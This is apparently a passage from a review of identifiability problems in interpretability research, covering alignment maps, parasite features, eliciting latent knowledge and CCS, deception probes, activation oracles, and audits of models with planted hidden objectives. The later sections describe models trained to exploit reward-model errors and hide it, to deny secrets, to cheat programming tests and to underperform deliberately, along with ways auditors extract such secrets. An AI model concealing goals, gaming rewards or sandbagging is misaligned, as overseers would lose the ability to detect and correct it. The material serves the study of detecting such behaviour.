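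Preferring simpler explanations still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity should decide between explanations, since a completely different one may need only one more unit. They suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

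### Alignment maps that can match any algorithm

Researchers usually restrict alignment maps to linear ones because they hypothesize that networks store variables as directions in the activations. Causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and there is growing evidence that networks store some variables nonlinearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

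The theorem makes two main assumptions about the network's layers. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, which is plausible for language models given Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem. Each layer must also have, for every output, some activations that lead to it. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

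These assumptions allow the map to work like a lookup table. Because the whole input can be recovered from the activations, the map can store the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the others. An intervention replaces the variable's value for the base input with its value for the source input. The map then looks up the algorithm's answer for that combination and converts the coordinates into activations that make the network output it. The network only has to be capable of producing the answer, because the map implements the algorithm.

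The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to answer "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both matched, or if neither did. When they used linear maps to test for an algorithm that compares each pair separately, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network had finished those comparisons by then. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons took place. The most complex maps also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

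The same problem also appears in language models. In the indirect object task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found something and that Kristi then gave it to someone, and it should continue with "Juana". A candidate algorithm records the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose one. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, at every size tested from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest sizes cannot do the task even after training. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task.

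One algorithm, whose only intermediate variable was a copy of the first list of numbers, stayed near 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the network's activations did seem to contain that list. A search can therefore fail in practice even when the theorem implies that a perfect map exists.

Testing a map on new material exposes some false matches. When the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, the learned map had low accuracy, as a lookup table would. A weaker test, with new sentences but familiar names, did not reveal the problem.

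Linear maps behaved more as hoped, since their accuracy in the largest Pythia model tracked the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representations but say they cannot justify that inference formally. Their "dilemma" is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable the network stores nonlinearly, while one who allows any map will find variables the network does not have. They know of no principled way to choose a level of map complexity in between.

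### Parasite features

Even a linear alignment map can create an apparent variable by connecting two unrelated directions. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a variable a parasite feature.

A thought experiment shows how this can happen. A competent English-language model writes "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter is", with a singular verb in both cases. Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) but has no outgoing connections would leave the model's outputs unchanged. Nobody would say that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

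An alignment map can make it look as though it does. Suppose that another direction controls the verb, with a value of −0.5 for these subjects and a plural verb whenever the value is above 0. The map uses a coordinate that runs diagonally between the neuron and this direction:

| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
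| Base with the source's diagonal coordinate | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The two subjects differ by 2 on the gender neuron. Replacing a masculine subject's diagonal coordinate with a feminine one adds half of this difference to the neuron and half to the verb direction, which makes the verb plural. The reverse replacement lowers the value along the verb direction, so the verb stays singular. These results are what we would expect if gender controlled the verb, but only the map connects the two.

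Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create such a feature under three conditions:

1. A steering direction exists, so that pushing the activations far enough along it one way or the other determines the output.
2. A discriminating direction exists that separates the two groups of inputs by a clear margin.
3. The groups are far enough apart, and each is compact enough, for one intervention strength to work for every pair of inputs.

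A numerical example illustrates the third condition. An intervention moves the activations along the steering direction by m times the difference between source and base along the discriminating direction, and the researcher's program can choose m. Suppose that inputs from different groups differ by at least 2, inputs from the same group differ by at most 0.5, a move of more than 0.8 always changes the output to the intended one, and a move of less than 0.3 never changes it. Then m must be above 0.4 for interventions between groups to work and below 0.6 for interventions within a group to do nothing. Any value in between, such as 0.5, gives perfect accuracy. If members of the same group could differ by 1, m would have to be below 0.3, and no value would work.

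None of these conditions requires the network to connect the two directions. The proof also assumes that the algorithm and the network give the same answers when nobody intervenes. A correct account of addition meets this assumption, but the invented rule about gender does not, because it would have the model write "the woman are". The theorem is therefore most relevant to algorithms that a researcher might seriously propose.

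Carrying in addition is such a case. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and adds one more to the tens if the ones digits sum to 10 or more. If the base is 27 + 64, which involves a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B using maps that only rotate the activations. Sutter and colleagues used slightly more flexible maps, which rotate the activations and then apply a linear function to two of the resulting coordinates. They found a "carry" that worked across many layers and worked best in layer 20.

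Its geometry matched that of a parasite feature. In the two coordinates, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. When the researchers applied the same kind of map to subject–verb agreement, which a competent model uses, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the verb.

The researchers then removed these two dimensions from the activations. Llama's accuracy at two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. In ten trials that removed two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent (± 0.13). The drop is slightly larger than a random removal would usually cause, but the model could still add almost as accurately as before. This is strong evidence that the model does not need the feature. It isn't conclusive, as Sutter and colleagues note, because language models can sometimes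 compensate for a missing component.

In a more telling experiment, the researchers trained new maps in which a carry changed the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No sensible way to add works like this, yet every map was at least 96.6 per cent accurate. Because the technique also finds a carry worth 3, finding a carry worth 10 does not show that Llama uses one. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a nonlinear form that these maps cannot find.

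### Whether such findings are illusions

The argument over findings like these goes back to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). It showed that replacing activations along a direction can change a model's output as if a feature had changed, even though the effect comes from a "dormant parallel pathway". The case resembles the inert neuron. One direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, while another can affect the output but normally has the same value for every input. Replacing activations along a diagonal between them transfers a difference from the first direction to the second, dormant one, which activates a pathway the model was not using.

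In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. For example, a model may store a number in two units but later use only one of them. Part of the direction that represents the number then has no effect on later layers, but this is no reason to reject the direction. Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions in the original experiments were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

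The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues ask what further evidence would show that an intervention on a direction reflects the model's own mechanism, but they do not reject such interventions in general. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.

Méloux and colleagues think the dispute ends once each side states what it wants from an explanation, since Wu and colleagues can point out that their explanation still predicts and controls the model. Stating these goals settles which explanations are useful, but leaves open the factual question of whether the model uses the pathway when nobody intervenes. A developer can use the parasitic carry to change Llama's answers by 10, but anyone who took it as an explanation of how Llama adds would be wrong.

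Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case of parasite features. They attribute the fault to connecting two causally unrelated directions, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. This avoids the objection about the number stored in two units, because both units carry the same variable. But it depends on what "causally unrelated" means, and they offer sufficient conditions rather than a definition. Gender and verb number are an easy case because gender doesn't affect verb number in English. But a carry should affect the tens digit, so the conclusion about Llama has to rest on the geometry, the removal experiment and the maps for absurd carries.

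### How much circuits vary in practice

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, so they estimate how important each connection is and keep the most important ones. They do this by replacing the signal passing through a connection with the signal from an altered prompt, measuring how much the output changes, and averaging the change over many prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines how much the resulting circuits vary.

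Measurements of importance vary even for a single connection. When researchers measured each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average. Exact measurement is slow, so most researchers use a fast approximation. With the approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

The researchers then drew 100 new samples from the original prompts, found a circuit for each, and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14 at that level. The overlap rose to about 0.8 when the researchers generated new prompts of the same kind or paraphrased the old ones. Circuits varied more in the two Llama models, which have about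 a billion parameters, than in GPT-2 small.

The choice of method made a larger difference. In one task, a Llama model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two ways of averaging and intervening on the same data produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Their circuit errors were 19 and 20 per cent, so the usual measure of quality barely distinguishes them.

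This resembles the ambiguity in the XOR networks, except that the XOR circuits reproduced their network perfectly, while the circuits in the variance study often reproduced their models poorly. In the indirect object task, every circuit for the same Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Differences between circuits that approximate a model poorly do not show that the model has several equally good explanations.

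Méloux and colleagues write that instability is consistent with a lack of identifiability but does not prove it, because some of it may come from small samples or rough approximations. Collecting more prompts would help separate these causes. If the overlap between resampled circuits rises towards 1, the problem was practical. More prompts cannot remove a disagreement between two methods that measure different things. For example, a small disturbance to the prompt and a large one may involve different parts of the network, so different circuits could be correct answers to different questions.

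One suggested provisional standard is to call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. A circuit could meet this standard and still be one of many equally good circuits, since a method that always breaks ties the same way will find the same one every time.

### Comparing against random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and proposes that AI researchers run their whole method on networks with the same architecture but random weights, to see whether it still produces an explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues ran this kind of check on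 sparse autoencoders.

The comparison gives a statistical test. If n out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (n + 1)/(B + 1). When none of 100 random networks does as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to probes on the language model BERT. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes trained on versions of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only at the middle layers. Random networks still preserve information about the words of the text, and those words alone are strong evidence of whether a review is positive. A comparison with guessing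 therefore doesn't separate what the network computed from information already in its input.

A control can also randomise only part of a model. For a probe that reads the location of places from a Pythia model, the researchers kept the model's learned codes for words and randomised only the layers that process them, which separates what the processing adds from what the codes already contain. The codes alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random processing reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

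Networks with random weights are an effective check on overly flexible alignment maps. If a map can match an algorithm perfectly to such a network, the same score on a trained network is not evidence that the trained network runs the algorithm.

An explanation can pass the test without being unique. In the network with two copying units, circuits A and B would both do better than circuits in most random networks, so the test could not distinguish them. Parasite features may pass too, because a trained model has learned directions that change its answers in orderly ways and a random one probably has not. A false algorithm is a better control for these features than a random network. The carry in Llama fails that control, because maps for a carry worth any amount from 1 to 9 work almost as well as possible.

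## Finding out what a model believes or aims at from its internals

Researchers who look for a carry in a network agree on what a carry is, but there is less agreement on what counts as a model's belief or aim. People can also usually check a report of what a model believes only against what they know themselves. In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, asked what happens when the model knows more than the people checking the report.

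### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake. If the predictor forecasts the video correctly even then, its internal state must somehow reflect the swap. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

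People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's model of the world and reports it in terms people understand. A human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would reach.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
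|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | yes | yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | no | no | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | yes | No |

An honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers to every question that people can label. They are therefore observationally equivalent, and more labels of the same kind will never distinguish them. Access to the model's activations doesn't help by itself, because both reporters use the same ones. Mistakes in the labels would make things worse, because the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes and so fits the data better than the honest reporter.

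One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that would fool other people, and label the result truthfully. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough viewer. If people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, a reporter that checks for all hundred will match the operator's labels but still be wrong when the system exploits a weakness that no person would think of.

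Christiano and colleagues conclude that training needs some built-in preference for the direct translator over other reporters that fit equally well. They admit they cannot define direct translation precisely or say why a direct translator should always exist. They limit the problem to questions with plain answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

### Telling mechanisms apart

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later looked for a method that needs no labels for tampering. In the training data, the forecast video looks right because the diamond is there, but after a swap it looks right because someone designed the fake to look right. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason for good-looking forecasts and then checking whether that reason still applies to each new forecast. This would only require noticing that a forecast came about in an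 unusual way, without having to find the concept "diamond" inside the predictor.

This plan needs a practical way to tell which of two mechanisms produced an output. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses Fermat's test for prime numbers to show how such a method might not exist. To test a number n, choose a smaller number a and divide aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a, because 2, 10 and 16 (one less than each factor) all divide 560 (one less than 561). A prime passes because it has no smaller factors, and 561 passes because of a coincidence among its factors, but the calculation looks the same in both cases.

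A stronger test can tell primes from composites such as 561 that pass Fermat's test. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 cannot be prime. But mathematicians used Fermat's test for a long time before they found reliable fast tests in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a good predictor without anyone having a way to tell its mechanisms apart.

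ARC knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that lacked a known efficient test to tell them apart. But it put the chance at only about 20 per cent that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out tampering.

This failure is neither structural nor practical non-identifiability as biologists use those terms, because the data are enough to determine the answer. Whether 561 is prime, for example, depends only on the number itself. The only thing missing may be a calculation efficient enough to run. If no such calculation exists, ARC points out, interpretability cannot detect tampering and training cannot teach a reporter to detect it. One of ARC's fallback options is to build sensors so that fooling them is harder than doing the intended task.

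Detectors of this kind have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors separated normal from unusual cases well on some tasks. In EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the mechanistic detectors consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations.

### Searching for truth without labels

Another approach, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses logic instead of human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few other features of a model would follow this rule.

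They write each yes–no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word no longer separates the two groups. They then train a linear probe to turn each text's activations into a probability that the text is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", the loss for the question is

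(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when at least one probability is zero, and it keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

Even a perfect loss does not determine which side of a probe means "true", because reversing every answer gives the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever reading was more accurate. On average across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels.

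A more interesting result came from prompts that began with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the activations contained information about the right answer that the output did not reflect, but it does not show that CCS had found the model's beliefs.

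Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish knowledge from other properties. For any yes–no property of the questions, such as whether they contain an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions that have the property and do the reverse for the others. The two probabilities then add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. Ten yes–no questions can be answered in 1,024 ways, and each of those ways has a probe with zero loss. A second theorem, using a slightly corrected loss, covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss.

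The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. Linear probes cannot produce most sets of answers, so the result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) states the remaining assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

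Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption by adding other prominent features. They ended prompts about film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion rather than the review's.

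In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. A human simulator would behave this way if the human it simulated were Alice. Even this interpretation is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film-review experiment may only have detected whether the prompt used the same word, "positive" or "negative", twice.

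Burns has suggested that few features behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and find the model's own beliefs among them. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Requiring the features to satisfy more rules of logic would not shorten the list much, since most of these groups and people also hold roughly consistent beliefs.

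### Probes for deception

Labels remove the competition between features, but they bring back the problem of the two reporters. A probe trained on statements people can check may have learned either what is true or what people think is true.

Probes for deception can still be accurate on the kind of data used to train them. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes' accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80 per cent on models with more than 7 billion, and above 90 per cent on versions of the larger models that were trained to reason.

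The researchers then removed the direction a probe had found, looked for another, and repeated this until no remaining direction predicted the label. They found 20 such directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others, so the direction a probe finds is only one of many.

A probe could also distinguish deceptive from honest arguments with high accuracy by detecting differences in style, confidence or what the prompt asked for, rather than deception itself. Lying requires believing that the statement is false, so a researcher who labels a model's statements as lies has already assumed something about its beliefs.

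### Putting activations into words

Newer methods produce sentences instead of a single number. An activation oracle is a copy of a model trained to answer questions about activations included in its prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million training examples, which included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes–no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the activations.

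They then tried the oracles on models with hidden information, including one group that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations.

But an activation oracle may only be reconstructing the prompt and answering from that, as any reader could. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that activations almost always determine the whole text, which makes such a reconstruction possible. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the model writing them could learn from the text.

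Researchers can rule this out only by asking for answers that are missing from the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, then gave them only a person's name. When asked for a detail such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles had therefore found information that was not in the text. But the open models that had learned the biographies were right over 80 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them directly.

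A single answer from an oracle is weak evidence. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The absence of an answer is also uninformative. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to express it.

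A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns without labelled answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns activations into a short English description, and a second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into activations. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without saying anything true about what the activation does. A passport number similarly identifies a person without describing what they do.

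*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) points out that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could repeat the original text word for word. Since the text determines the activations, this could in principle reconstruct them perfectly. A private code would work too. NLAs write ordinary English because their developers first train them on summaries written by Claude, then penalise them for moving away from that style. These training choices select one solution from a large equivalence class.

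Interventions provide separate evidence. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations, which changed the model's choices. The altered state was therefore causally connected to the choice. But Šekrst and Geld argue that it could have been a belief, a representation of the task's instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to the intervention in the same way.

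Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs with Qwen3-8B on questions with known answers, such as the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every way of phrasing these questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it read the text itself. The descriptions can therefore reveal information that a model has but doesn't report.

A harder test was whether the NLA's description could explain why Qwen had made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. If Qwen got this last question wrong, the description had to show whether the mark was the cause. The researchers could check this because they had also asked Qwen the question without the mark. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training. Bazzani and Mossing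 suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

On some other tests, scores fell later in training even though the reconstructions kept getting closer. This supports Šekrst and Geld's argument that a good reconstruction is not the same as a good explanation. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. But the judge can check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking, so it has the same limit as the people who label videos of the vault.

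### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can get around the missing labels by planting a secret in a model and asking someone else to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model also exploited other errors that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

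Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. The three that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The experiment does not show whether access to the weights made the difference, because the successful teams also had the data. A team that found documents about reward-model errors in the training data would have a large clue even if it never looked at activations. Four teams are also too few to show how much either kind of access helped.

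Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later compared the methods more directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One hinted at a secret word, one followed coded instructions, and one gave answers that suited a user of a particular gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then used different tools to guess the secret.

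The best tools did not use activations. Prefilling (starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and letting the model continue) revealed the coded instruction or the gender more than 90 per cent of the time. So did having the model write the user's side of the conversation. Tools that read activations helped less. When someone asks directly for the secret, the model can refuse without using it, so the activations may not contain the secret.

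*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses at the planted behaviour was right.

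With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which needed no internal access, raised this to 58 per cent by using another model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue. Tools that used activations helped with one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the rate by nearly 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, which combined this stronger training with example conversations, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

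Internal tools sometimes gave the investigator a clue that it could not use. For example, some models were trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. In other cases the clue was enough. Among models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the investigator found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without tools, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It also succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling, so internal access was not necessary.

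These results don't show that behaviour is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### What finding a planted secret shows

An auditor looking for a planted secret knows that one exists. Cywiński and colleagues also told their auditor what kind of secret each model had. For the gender model this left two possibilities, so a single informative clue could be enough to decide between them. Someone examining an ordinary model for unwanted goals has no short list of possibilities, and the model may not have any unwanted goals.

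False alarms matter more outside these experiments. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. Suppose a method finds 58 per cent of hidden goals but also reports a hidden goal in 10 per cent of harmless models. If 1 model in 100 has a hidden goal, only about 5.5 per cent of the models the method flags will have one.

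Training a model to hold a secret can also make the secret easier to find. Cywiński and colleagues first trained the secret-word and gender models almost entirely on examples involving the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and tools that read activations worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data to prevent this. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may be easier to investigate than ones whose unwanted behaviour develops more diffusely.

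Investigators can often compare the altered model with the original as well. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained on the original model loses little accuracy when used on lightly altered versions. But when a goal develops during a model's main training, investigators have no otherwise identical model without that goal to use for comparison.

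A method's failure on planted secrets is probably more informative than its success. If it can't find a goal that someone planted in a short round of extra training, there is little reason to trust it to find one that developed gradually. The argument isn't conclusive, because a goal that arose in ordinary training might be easier to find. It might affect more of the model's behaviour, and the model might not have been trained to hide it.

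Even in these experiments, researchers know what they trained a model to do but not how it represents what it learned. The gender model may represent "this user is a woman", or only "give the answer that would suit a woman". Either would produce the answers it learned to give, and an auditor who guesses "female" would be scored as correct in both cases. Asking the model for a story about the user might distinguish the two, since only the first should lead it to make the main character a woman.

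## Which claims need a unique answer, and what evidence each needs

An auditor can use either explanation to predict the answers the gender model learned to give, but has to know which explanation is right to predict the model's story about the user.

*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) applies the definition of identifiability to questions like these. Every mechanism that fits the evidence must imply the same answer, but many mechanisms can fit.

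### Predictions from models with unidentifiable parts

A doctor choosing a dose can use any version of the drug model that fits the blood data, but the versions make different predictions once something blocks elimination from the blood. Alsammani writes that the reliability of forecasts and intervention analysis depends on whether the parameters can be uniquely recovered. This is true for predicting the effect of the block, but choosing a dose doesn't require unique parameters.

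Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023), in *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, simulated a chain of four proteins in which each activates the next. They fitted a model with nine parameters to noisy measurements of the last protein alone. Each parameter remained uncertain by a factor of about 100. The model still accurately predicted the last protein's response to two very different patterns of stimulation, but it could not predict the responses of the other three proteins.

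It also predicted the last protein's response after the researchers multiplied or divided any one parameter by 10. This is probably because the data mainly constrain ratios of rates, and multiplying a rate by 10 changes a ratio by the same factor whatever the rate's original value. But in the drug model, the elimination rate is part of a sum, so the same proportional change has different effects in the two versions. Halving elimination from the blood would raise total exposure by half in Model A and leave it unchanged in Model B.

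Models with unidentified parameters have also made successful predictions about real cells. In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, Brown, Hill and colleagues modelled how rat tumour cells respond to two growth factors, using 48 rate parameters, most of which nobody had measured precisely. They generated hundreds of parameter sets that fitted the data and treated a prediction as unreliable if it differed between sets. They report that the resulting predictions were highly specific and accurate.

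Weekly case counts from the 2010 dengue epidemic in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, determine how fast the disease spreads but not whether a common control measure would stop it. In *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, Kao and Eisenberg (2018) fitted a standard model to these counts and found that two very different sets of parameters fitted almost equally well. The two sets also gave similar estimates, 1.30 and 1.33, of how many people one infected person would infect in a population without immunity. Kao and Eisenberg then simulated removing 10 per cent of mosquito larvae each day. With one set of parameters the epidemic shrank only slightly, and with the other it died out early.

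The model is structurally identifiable, so this failure is practical, but better surveillance would barely help. When Kao and Eisenberg added simulated daily counts of larvae and adult mosquitoes, the estimates hardly narrowed. The whole model became practically identifiable only when they fixed at least four of the six unknown parameters, which would mean measuring them in the laboratory or the field.

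Nobody carried out the dengue intervention, so we don't know which forecast was wrong. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) could check their forecasts because they had simulated the epidemic. Their model closely fitted the infections with symptoms and the recoveries, but one fitting method greatly overestimated infections without symptoms and another greatly underestimated them. With official Italian data, they found 40 sets of parameters that fitted well but gave widely different estimates of undetected infections.

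### When biologists trust such models

Biologists disagree about whether to use unidentifiable models. Sher, Niederer and colleagues (2022) report in *A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability* that some drug developers accept such a model if it has passed suitable tests, because a simpler one might omit the mechanism a new drug would target. Others hold that only an identifiable model has predictive power. Sher and colleagues suggest that the choice should depend on what the model is for. Predicting the response to a dose between two tested doses requires less of a model than predicting the effect of a new combination of drugs.

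One precaution, which Brown and colleagues took, is to make each prediction with many parameter sets that fit the data instead of only the best one. If the predictions agree, the uncertainty about the parameters doesn't matter for that question. If they disagree, the disagreement shows what to measure next.

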